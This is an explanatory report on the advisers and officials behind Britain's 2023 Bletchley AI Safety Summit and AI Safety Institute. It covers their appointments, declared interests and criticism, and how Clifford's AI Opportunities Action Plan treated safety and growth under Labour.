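# The advisers and officials behind Britain's 2023 AI summit and their influence on Labour's AI policy

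## The people who built the 2023 summit and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on the second day launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests such models. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, sponsored both projects, and a small group of investors, advisers, officials and researchers carried them out. After the Conservatives lost the general election in July 2024, several of the group kept their posts or found new ones under Labour, whose AI policy put much more emphasis on economic growth.

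Ministers kept the summit's subject narrow. In a UK government press release of 24 August 2023, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, they said the talks would consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier, and how countries could reduce them by acting together. In September the government set five objectives, listed in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included agreement on what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer, joint research on evaluating what models can do, and a showcase of the good that safe AI could bring.

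Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Three months later, the UK government reported that the signatories had agreed that AI "poses significant risks". According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, they also agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind current AI, chaired the writing group, and the institute housed its secretariat.

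### From a growth taskforce to a safety institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million on 24 April 2023. (A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of data so that it can do many different tasks.) The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about the economy. The taskforce was to move as quickly as the team that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, give the country "sovereign" AI capabilities, and spread the use of foundation models through business and public services. It would spend its money on infrastructure and public procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. Donelan called safety the greatest capability the country could develop, but her reason was that it would give businesses and the public the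 confidence to adopt the technology.

A House of Lords committee later traced the quick change in emphasis month by month in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). On 7 June Sunak announced the summit. On 18 June his government named the investor Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. On 7 July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created that year, confirmed that it had disbanded the AI Council, an expert body whose job included promoting the use of AI in business. In September the government renamed Hogarth's team the Frontier AI Taskforce and closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Sunak announced AISI on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to the committee. The institute's launch on 2 November put the taskforce on a permanent footing, according to the UK government's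 *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Under its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI took over the taskforce's research and testing, while DSIT kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building British capability. This separated the project's safety work from its growth work eight months before Labour came to power.

AISI was set up to evaluate advanced AI systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its early evaluations were to cover misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or weapons), effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, where people could no longer constrain what a system does. It had little formal power. According to the paper, AISI was not a regulator, did not certify any system as safe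 and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Its access to models depended on pledges that the leading companies had made to the taskforce and that ministers hoped they would extend. Even so, within three months of the summit AISI had begun pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it.

Security was part of the work from the beginning, more than a year before the decision to put "Security" in the institute's name. The founding paper puts "both AI safety and security" within AISI's scope, and the taskforce's advisory board already included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

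Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Lords committee that AISI would have about £400 million up to the end of the decade. The original grant was £100 million, with £35.5 million for the financial year 2023–24 and £64.5 million for 2024–25. Ministers promised to repeat the second amount every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI kept showing that it needed the money. That would bring the total to a little over £420 million.

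### The posts, and what an election does to them

When the government changes, a prime minister's special advisers lose their posts, but civil servants stay. Special advisers are political appointees who work for a minister, and their posts also end if that minister leaves office. Civil servants are permanent, politically neutral officials who serve whichever party is in government.

An outside expert whom a minister appoints directly falls between these two. The UK government's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) defines a direct ministerial appointment as one to a non-statutory office, usually a short-term advisory role such as leading a review. The appointment has an end date, and an election does not by itself end it early. A new minister can let it run out, renew it or offer the expert something else. The chair of a public body is more secure still, because the body has its own legal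 existence and the chair has a fixed term. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded body for high-risk research.

The taskforce's status also mattered, because if Sunak had run it out of his own office with political staff, it could have closed when he left. Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government, and he reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. But as he explained in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the first of his progress reports, it was functionally part of DSIT, whose most senior official answered for its spending.

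| Person | Background before 2023 | Post in 2023–24 | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Start-up investor; chair of ARIA | Summit representative, August to November 2023; vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board | Short-term ministerial appointee |
| Ian Hogarth | Start-up founder and investor | Chair of the taskforce, then of AISI, from June 2023 | Unpaid ministerial appointee |
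| Henry de Zoete | Special adviser, start-up founder, investor | Prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 | Adviser in Downing Street |
| Jonathan Black | Government negotiator and security official | Summit representative, 2023 | Short-term appointee from an official career |
| Ollie Ilott | Civil servant | Director of the taskforce, then of AISI, from September 2023 | Civil servant |
| Jade Leung | AI governance researcher | Chief technology officer of AISI; joined in 2023 | Specialist on the staff |
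| Geoffrey Irving | AI safety researcher | Chief scientist of AISI; joined in 2024 | Specialist on the staff |

### Investors and founders

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in technology start-ups, and had chaired ARIA since 2022. His AI work for Sunak began in April 2023, when the government asked him to advise on developing the Foundation Model Taskforce while it looked for a chair. According to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, he served as the prime minister's representative for the summit from 1 August to 2 November. The role was diplomatic, and he and Jonathan Black were to bring governments, companies and experts to a shared view of what safety measures frontier AI needed. From September he was also vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, which Hogarth cited as evidence of how closely the taskforce and the summit worked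 together. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists, besides his government roles, his directorship of Entrepreneur First and non-executive seats at three companies.

Clifford's earlier career included no AI safety research. His business was helping people to start companies, and the taskforce he helped to design in April 2023 had a brief for adoption and national capability. He took on a safety remit three months later, with the summit. He had therefore worked on growth before he had any public role in safety, which complicates the argument that he later turned safety expertise to the service of growth. In 2023 he gained the trust of ministers and officials and a working acquaintance with the leading AI companies, rather than safety expertise. Within three weeks of the election, Labour drew on these relationships by asking him to lead a review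 of AI policy.

Hogarth was an entrepreneur and investor who also saw dangers in AI. He founded Songkick, a concert-listings start-up, and the venture capital firm Plural. The UK government's announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, noted that he had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* reported that he had invested in more than 40 start-ups. On 12 September 2023 he told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that companies and countries were racing to build very powerful systems, and that if he had to choose he would call the technology underhyped. He said the leading companies were "marking their own homework" on safety, and he wanted people inside government who understood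 the models well enough to check them.

Hogarth spent his first months hiring. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten people with what Hogarth called real frontier expertise, although some of them could have earned ten times as much in industry. He measured progress by the team's combined years of experience, which reached 50 by early September. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, his second progress report, counted 150 years at the end of October, along with 11 partner organisations. The early partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests whether models can copy themselves and operate without human help, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits.

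Hogarth owned shares in companies he would now be examining. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four holdings directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their June 2023 valuation, so he gained nothing from events after he took office, and arranged to make no personal profit from Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, a British AI company, though the department did not require it. He remained a partner at Plural throughout, on condition that he stayed out of its decisions about companies within the institute's remit. He told the Lords there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares to do it.

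Clifford's and Hogarth's business interests overlapped. As of February 2025, Clifford's register listed an investment in Plural's fund and shares in Phasecraft, a company that Hogarth chaired. Clifford too had by then sold a holding in Faculty. None of this is improper, and both men declared it, but it gives an idea of how small a circle Sunak recruited from.

Henry de Zoete had a background in both politics and business. He was a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and sat on the board of the Cabinet Office from 2020. In between, according to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he co-founded Look After My Bills, which switched households to cheaper energy tariffs. He sold it in 2019 and later invested in more than a hundred start-ups. He joined Downing Street in 2023 as Sunak's adviser on AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry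 de Zoete*, he led Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI, and was joint lead negotiator for the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. His post ended with Sunak's government in July 2024.

Credit for the 2023 summit and the AI Safety Institute is hard to divide among these people. According to his biographies, de Zoete led the summit and the setting-up of the institute. Clifford and Black led the summit's negotiations, Hogarth chaired the institute, and Ilott was its founding director. These descriptions may all be accurate, but biographies and press notices are poor evidence of who decided what.

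### Officials

Jonathan Black had been a deputy national security adviser and Britain's sherpa to the G7 and the G20, the official who negotiates on a leader's behalf before the leaders meet. In 2023 he was a fellow at the Blavatnik School of Government in Oxford, according to Business MK's *Bletchley Park to host global AI Safety Summit*. His pairing with Clifford made sense because Clifford knew the companies and Black knew how governments reach agreements.

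Ollie Ilott ran the taskforce from day to day. He had been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, and then worked on Brexit in the civil service from 2017 to 2020, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*. He went on to lead the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce, and then the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office. Hogarth brought him in as director in September 2023, thanked Sunak for letting him go, and praised his "General Groves" energy, after the army officer who managed the building of the first atomic bomb. Ilott had no background in AI, but he knew how to get things done in Whitehall. Hogarth, the chair, lacked that knowledge because he came from outside government and, as he admitted, was still learning to "speak 'civil service'".

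### Safety researchers

Of the seven, only Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving had made the risks of AI their profession. Leung helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and studies how governments and companies should control the technology. She then led governance work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Her publications on GovAI's web page *Jade Leung* include a paper on how to regulate frontier AI and another on how to test models for extreme risks, so she had already helped to work out some of what AISI would do. She had joined the taskforce by 30 October 2023, when the UK government published the taskforce's second progress report, and became AISI's chief technology officer.

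Irving joined in 2024 from Google DeepMind, where he had led research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In 2018, while at OpenAI, he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a method called debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge follows the argument to choose an answer they could not have checked alone. Christiano later joined the taskforce's advisory board, and Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI was set up to examine.

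### The criticism of 2023

Critics complained that the people Sunak chose were too close to AI companies and cared about the wrong risks. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, made both complaints. It pointed out that the founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in its £130 million funding round in 2022. It also traced Christiano's years at OpenAI and the grants that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher helping the taskforce, had received from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its followers regard preventing catastrophe from advanced AI as a priority. According to the report, these connections explain why the summit dealt with distant catastrophe and neglected existing harms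 such as biased algorithms and monopoly.

The connections are real, but the argument The Citizens draws from them is weaker. It counts members of the advisory board as members of the taskforce, and passes over those who do not fit the pattern: the director of GCHQ, two national security officials, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor. It describes Clifford as "deep in Google money" based on investments by two people who had sold their company to Google. It makes its charge mostly through questions, and does not identify a decision that a connection changed.

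The Lords committee examined the same problem more carefully. It found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the policy changes that followed, and it commended him for accepting a financial loss. But it objected that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that he had sold his shares and had published too little about the terms. It recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment. The UK government first published a register of Hogarth's interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started, when Labour was in power.

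The committee was also worried about regulatory capture, which happens when the firms a government oversees come to shape the rules in their own favour. This can happen even when nobody's shares are involved, because officials who lack technical knowledge may come to depend on a small circle of like-minded industry experts. The committee called the risk "real and growing" and asked for outside challenge to be built into DSIT's work. When it asked Camrose what his department was doing, he spoke of removing barriers for smaller companies but offered no new safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that after the government's formal reply, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, still listed regulatory capture among the matters on which ministers had not done enough.

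More than 100 organisations signed an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, which Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) announced. The Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group helped to coordinate it. In the passage that UNI Global Union reproduced, the signatories called the summit a closed-door event preoccupied with remote "existential risks", when millions of people already felt the harms of AI "in the here and now". They wanted workers and affected communities to be included. In September, Baroness Harding had put it to Hogarth that his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that a team made up only of AI researchers would struggle to design good safeguards.

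The Lords committee, by contrast, thought that innovation had suffered most. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told its members that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks while its plans for skills and industrial adoption slipped. The committee agreed, and in February 2024 it concluded that ministers were not striking the right balance. It urged them to set out a more positive vision and pay more attention to responsible innovation. It also argued that a country without a thriving AI industry will not keep the experts it needs for safety work, a view that later appealed to Labour's advisers. A committee chaired by a Conservative had publicly called for a return to growth five months before the election.

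Hogarth replied to Harding that the taskforce faced "a sequencing challenge". He said that officials were receiving warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, that ignoring them could do great harm, and that a small team that tried to do everything would achieve nothing. The team could think about the opportunities once it had the dangers under control. Eleven weeks into the job, he also asked for patience and pointed to Stokes-Lampard as a voice from outside security and AI. This was a fair defence of how a new team spent its first summer, but he assumed that the same team would eventually work on the opportunities, and seven weeks later the government assigned that work to DSIT instead. Critics who wanted attention to present harms could take more comfort from AISI's founding paper, which included plans to test for bias, privacy harms and manipulation.

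Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, replied that the work had stayed balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. The committee noted programmes on fairness and business adoption that supported her view. Camrose said that DSIT had closed the older advisory bodies to be more agile, and denied that it had lost interest in responsible innovation. In a session transcribed by the UK Parliament, he conceded that building the institute and running the summit had led ministers to talk mostly about safety, and said he wished they could give safety and innovation "equal emphasis".

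Under Labour the emphasis shifted much further, but many of the people stayed. One explanation of their role is that they protected safety work from a government intent on growth. Another is that they helped turn safety expertise into security and growth policy.

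## Who left and who stayed at the July 2024 election

Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak as prime minister the next day. Sunak's special advisers lost their posts automatically. Of the seven people who had done most to organise the summit and set up AISI, only Henry de Zoete lost a job. Five kept their public posts, and Jonathan Black had finished his summit work eight months earlier.

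De Zoete's departure is a little odd, because his post was formally in the civil service, as Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. But he had been advising Sunak specifically, and judging by the dates, the job probably ended with Sunak's premiership. According to his official UK government biography, he still sat on a data and technology working group for the health department's ten-year plan in 2024–25, and DSIT hired him again in March 2026.

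Black went back to national security. He was a deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2022 and the Heywood Fellow at Oxford for 2024, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Jonathan Black*. The Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black*, a later but undated profile, lists him as a deputy national security adviser again and puts both the summit and the fellowship in the past. The order of the posts suggests that he returned under Labour.

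The leadership of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) hardly changed. In early 2025 the institute's *AISI Team* page still listed Ollie Ilott as director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving as one of three research directors and Ian Hogarth as chair. Less prominent officials stayed too. Nate Burnikell, who had been head of safety in the original taskforce, later held several senior posts at the institute, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Clifford remained chair of ARIA and a member of AISI's advisory board.

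Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders and the first frontier AI researcher in DSIT, announced on 5 August that he had left the civil service after two years. He gave no reason for leaving. In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024), Clifford said that few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for the state's progress on AI, and Hogarth thanked him for making the institute happen.

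This continuity is weak evidence of influence. Ilott, Leung and Irving worked for the state and would have kept their jobs under any government that kept the institute. Hogarth's position was less secure because he was a ministerial appointee, and the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, could have replaced him. Labour quickly gave new work to only one of the five, Clifford.

### What Labour had promised

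In opposition, Labour had attacked Sunak's AI policy as too soft on the companies. On 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit closed, the party promised to make developers report to the government before training any model above a certain level of capability. Developers would also have to carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Sunak had just said he would not "rush to regulate", and Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, called him an "inaction man" who warned of threats to the nation and then did nothing about them (LBC, *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*, 2023). Kyle did not object to the summit's subject or to the people who ran it.

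Labour's promise became more modest over the next seven months. In February 2024 Kyle told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one, so that companies would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. By 12 June he was reassuring investors and executives at London Tech Week that Labour did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, according to Davies (2024) in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*. A law would require the leading companies to release their safety data, hold them to standards they had already accepted, and bind any newcomers to the same terms. In the remarks Davies quoted, Kyle no longer mentioned reports before training.

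In the same speech Kyle said Labour would keep AISI and "put it on a statutory footing". AISI was part of DSIT, so a minister could change its purpose or close it without asking Parliament. An act of Parliament would have given it duties that only another act could remove. This was the most direct protection anyone in the Labour leadership had offered for safety work, and it did not depend on who worked at the institute.

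Labour was also committed to growth well before it hired Clifford. Sifted's *The brains behind UK Labour's tech policy* (October 2023) described Starmer as surrounded by "technology optimists". In the June speech, Kyle cited an official scenario in which widespread use of AI made the economy more productive, and said it was "staggering" that the Conservatives had passed up those gains. He wanted DSIT to push businesses to adopt AI, and government to stop obstructing companies trying to build data centres.

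In the manifesto chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, Labour said it would support the AI sector through its industrial strategy, remove planning barriers to new data centres, and introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The manifesto did not explain what the companies would have to do.

The King's Speech, in which a government sets out its plans for new laws, was vaguer still. On 17 July the King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful AI models. The UK government's official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names a bill in square brackets after most of the legislative promises, but not after the sentence on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that the government had stopped short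 of proposing a specific law. In *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, the law firm Bird & Bird reported finding nothing in the accompanying briefing notes about what the law would contain.

Nine days later Kyle was more definite, telling MPs in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that the legislation would put AISI on a statutory footing and give it a permanent remit. It would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models, with a focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and would create no new rules for people who merely used AI. He justified it partly by saying that it would end uncertainty for developers and raise business confidence. A consultation would follow "shortly".

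In December Kyle told lawmakers that the law would be no stricter than the voluntary arrangements, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. The government had not introduced a bill by then, and did not introduce one in the following year. Clifford had finished his review three months before Kyle's remark, so his advice may have affected it. His advice cannot explain the earlier retreat between November 2023 and June 2024, when Labour was in opposition and Clifford held his posts under Sunak.

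### Clifford's commission

Kyle announced Clifford's appointment in the same written statement in which he promised the AI law. Clifford was to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, with recommendations due by September. His register of interests, published by the UK government, lists his term as lead reviewer as 22 July to 3 September 2024, so he started 18 days after the election and four days before the announcement.

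The terms of reference, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), were almost entirely about the economy. They asked Clifford to consider how Britain could:

- build an AI sector able to compete globally;
- use AI to raise growth and productivity and to support the government's wider aims;
- increase the use of AI in public services and the rest of the economy;
- improve the things that adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and "regulatory reforms".

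They do not mention safety or AISI, and they mention regulation only in the last line, as something to reform so that more people would use AI. Kyle's statement to Parliament was slightly broader, since he asked for measures to encourage "responsible adoption". But he also kept Clifford's plan, which was meant to find growth, separate from the proposed law on AI developers, on which DSIT would consult.

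Because of that division of labour, his brief did not require him to say anything about dangerous models. If he wrote little about them, he was following instructions, and any defence of AISI would have been more than ministers had asked for.

Kyle also created an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to carry out the plan. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said that it would unlock AI's "full potential" to make the economy more productive. *DSIT announces new AI Opportunities Unit* (Markson, 2024) reported that in the same week Starmer moved three digital teams from the Cabinet Office into the department, including the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the public sector. DSIT had kept the job of promoting AI when AISI took over the safety work in 2023. It now had a unit for that job, with the chancellor's support and a plan on the way, while AISI was still waiting for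 its law.

Clifford was an active technology investor, and the terms of reference left officials to work with him to "identify and address" any conflicts of interest. The register does not show what they agreed. It lists 15 conditions for his next post, as the prime minister's adviser from January 2025, including a ban on new investments in AI companies, but none for the review. One of the 15 required him to try to sell his stake in Faculty, as Hogarth had already done, so he probably still owned Faculty shares when he was drawing up recommendations on how government should buy and use AI. The Lords committee had asked DSIT five months earlier to be more open about this kind of arrangement.

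### The shelved supercomputer

A week after Kyle announced the review, the government withdrew £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, £800 million of it was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would have been able to do a billion billion calculations a second and been 50 times faster than any in the country. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power for AI. An earlier £300 million for the resource was not cut because the government had already distributed it, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

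DSIT said the Conservatives had announced the money without ever putting it in the department's budget. Reeves had told Parliament that same week that the last government had left £22 billion of unfunded plans, according to UKTN's *Labour shelves £1.3bn Tory-pledged AI compute projects* (2024). Ministers were also cancelling hospital and railway projects. Andrew Griffith, the shadow technology secretary, replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year. This does not really answer DSIT's point, since a department can underspend in one year and still have no money set aside for an £800 million machine.

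Kyle went further in November, telling a Lords committee, "I did not cut anything, because the programme did not exist," as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Kyle: Edinburgh supercomputer 'did not exist' without funding* (2024). He said he could have taken the money from the rest of his budget, asked the Treasury for money it did not have, or carried on pretending. The university had spent £31 million on a building for the computer and had good reason to think the programme existed, but nobody produced a document showing that the Treasury had approved the funds.

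The decision was awkwardly timed, because Kyle had just asked Clifford to work out how much computing power the country would need. It also affected the AI Research Resource, a project close to the summit team. When Rajkumar announced his departure a few days later, he named it among the things he had helped to create. BBC News mentioned Clifford's review in its report but did not indicate that anyone had consulted him about the decision.

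In its first month, the Labour government took money away from computing projects that its own growth policy needed, while AISI's leaders stayed in place. Labour's arrival therefore did not simply move money from safety to growth. Labour had chosen its direction, but the Treasury decided what it could afford, and having the summit's organisers available did not protect a large AI project from cuts.

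### Why Labour chose a Conservative government's adviser

Kyle briefly explained his choice of Clifford in the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan*, saying that Clifford "brings a wealth of experience and shares my ambition" for using AI to drive growth. In his foreword to the finished plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, he called the commission "one of my first acts" and argued that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI, as it had led on safety. This is more a reason for wanting a plan than for choosing Clifford to write it. Starmer also had some part in the decision, since Kyle later told MPs that "the Prime Minister and I" had set the task, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan Debate* (2025).

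Other reasons for choosing Clifford have to be inferred. *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, cited his good reputation in British business, especially among AI start-ups. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) said that the government had relied on his expertise and his "deep ties to Silicon Valley". Both were published after the plan appeared, and neither quoted a minister on the choice. The reasons are still plausible, because Labour had been courting technology companies for months and Clifford knew many of their founders.

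Clifford was also a convenient choice because Kyle wanted recommendations within weeks, and Clifford already chaired one public body, advised another and knew DSIT's officials. Sunak's government had appointed him as an outside expert and he was not formally a Conservative, so Labour could employ him without taking on a political opponent's staff.

It is unclear whether Clifford and Labour had been in contact before the election. His appointment 18 days into the new government could mean that they had, or that Kyle was in a hurry. UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle* (2024) reported Kyle saying in March 2024 that Labour was writing its own AI strategy, but the government's announcements in July did not connect that work with Clifford.

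Labour does not seem to have chosen him for his safety work. The July press release described him as a technology entrepreneur and the chair of ARIA, and mentioned neither the Bletchley summit nor his seat on AISI's board. But officials writing about economic growth for a new Labour minister had little reason to mention the summit, which was Sunak's best-known achievement in AI.

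## What the AI Opportunities Action Plan said about safety and growth

The government published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, along with a reply to each of its 50 recommendations. In his foreword to the reply, Starmer endorsed the plan and said it would make Britain "an AI superpower". The plan is the fullest record of what an organiser of the Bletchley summit recommended when a government asked him for growth.

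Clifford may not have written every word of the Action Plan. His term as lead reviewer ended on 3 September 2024, according to the UK government's register of his interests. But a footnote in the plan cites an education department report consulted on 3 December 2024, so somebody was still working on the text three months later. In February 2025 an MP asked whether the technology department had edited the plan before publication. The junior technology minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that it was "an independent report" and that Clifford had regularly updated ministers on his progress, which does not answer the question. Clifford put his name to the plan and wrote parts of it in the first person, so it is fair to hold him responsible for it. But ministers or their officials may have contributed to the passages that suit ministers especially well.

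### The plan for growth

The first of the plan's three parts makes 30 recommendations on computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Clifford divided computing power into three kinds: "sovereign" capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, domestic capacity that private firms run in Britain, and international capacity that the country can use through agreements with allies. He expected the sovereign share to be the smallest, but still wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. He assumed that a pound would by then buy eight times as much computing, so a twentyfold expansion would cost about two and a half times the earlier spending.

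The Action Plan assumes in another footnote that AI's computing requirements will grow fourfold every year. At that rate they would rise about a thousandfold in five years, so an expansion of this size might keep British researchers in work but would not let them match the frontier companies. Clifford also told ministers to decide on the exascale supercomputer "as soon as possible", less than six months after they had shelved it. He had not, however, reviewed the need for supercomputers outside AI.

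Private companies would build most of the rest. Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, places where data-centre developers would get quicker planning decisions and easier access to electricity. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, as the first zone. It wanted a private partner to build a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 500.

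Clifford asked officials to find at least five valuable public datasets that the planned National Data Library could open to AI researchers, and to offer data together with computing power to attract start-ups to Britain. He also wanted universities to help train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, and wanted the government itself to recruit a small number of elite researchers.

The 19 recommendations in the second part are about adoption, mainly in public services. Clifford proposed a method called "Scan > Pilot > Scale", in which officials would look for promising tools, test them quickly with small sums, and use central funding to spread the successful ones across the country. Spending controls would tighten only as contracts grew. For private business, he proposed AI Sector Champions, people from industries such as finance and the life sciences who would write adoption plans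 for their sectors.

The third part has a single recommendation, number 50, the most ambitious in the plan. Clifford proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI that would invest in AI companies, set up joint ventures, and offer firms computing power, data, help moving staff to Britain, and contacts in the national security community. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford did not expect the market alone to fund a challenger to the leading companies. He modelled the unit on Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which directed much of their countries' industrial growth.

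Kyle promised Parliament that this unit would have "the agility of the Vaccines Task Force" (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). Sunak's ministers had made the same comparison in April 2023 for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Clifford had advised before it took up safety. Most of the Action Plan would have fitted easily into that earlier announcement, so the plan does not look like a safety expert's conversion to growth.

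### Eight recommendations out of 50

Eight of the recommendations touch on safety, security, AISI, regulators or assurance (checking whether an AI product works as its maker claims). The table lists them with the government's replies.

| No. | What Clifford recommended | The government's reply | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reduce the security and sustainability risks of AI infrastructure, partly by working with the intelligence agencies | Agree; DSIT to cover this in a long-term compute strategy | Spring 2025 |
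| 20 | Create a headhunting team for elite AI researchers, some of whom might join AISI | Agree; two departments to consider how | Spring 2026 |
| 23 | Keep supporting and expanding AISI; act quickly to clarify how the state will regulate frontier models | Agree; funding to come through spending reviews; DSIT to consult on a law and make AISI a statutory body | Spring 2025 |
| 25 | Pay for regulators to build up their AI skills | Agree; departments to identify what their regulators need before the 2025 Spending Review | Spring 2025 |
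| 26 | Tell regulators, in their official guidance, to enable safe AI innovation | Agree, where there is a problem and the law allows such guidance | From spring 2025 |
| 27 | Work with regulators to speed up AI in priority sectors, for example through sandboxes | Agree; the Regulatory Innovation Office to identify the sectors | From spring 2025 |
| 28 | Require all regulators to publish each year how they have enabled AI-driven innovation and growth | Agree; departments to request reports from regulators with significant AI activity | From spring 2025 |
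| 29 | Invest in assurance tools and expand AISI's grants for research on wider AI safety | Agree; DSIT to seek extra money for the grants and support its existing assurance work | Spring 2026 |

The total of eight makes safety look more prominent than it was. Recommendation 5 is mostly about data centres, and recommendation 20 mentions AISI as one of several places where a recruit might work. Recommendations 25 to 28 are about regulators, and three of them would push regulators to help AI products reach the market. Only recommendations 23 and 29 are mainly about having the government find out whether AI systems are dangerous or unreliable.

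Recommendation 28 went furthest in the other direction. Clifford wanted ministers to consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" if annual reports did not make regulators bold enough. The body could license trials of AI products, override sector rules, and take on liability if something went wrong. Ministers accepted a weaker version of the reporting duty, as the table shows, and did not mention the central body in their reply.

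Recommendation 23 is the plan's best evidence for the moderating explanation, that people like Clifford protected safety work. Nobody had asked him to write about AISI, but he advised a government seeking growth to keep funding the institute's model tests, its research on making AI safe, and its work on society's resilience to AI. He noted that AISI was the first such institute to test frontier models before their release.

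It is harder to show that the recommendation changed anything. In his written statement of July 2024, Kyle had already promised to give AISI a permanent remit in law, which was more than Clifford asked for. Ministers had no plan to close the institute and left the size of its budget to the next spending review. Clifford's support may have helped officials negotiate that budget, and it made the institute part of a programme the prime minister had personally endorsed.

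### Why the government should care about safety

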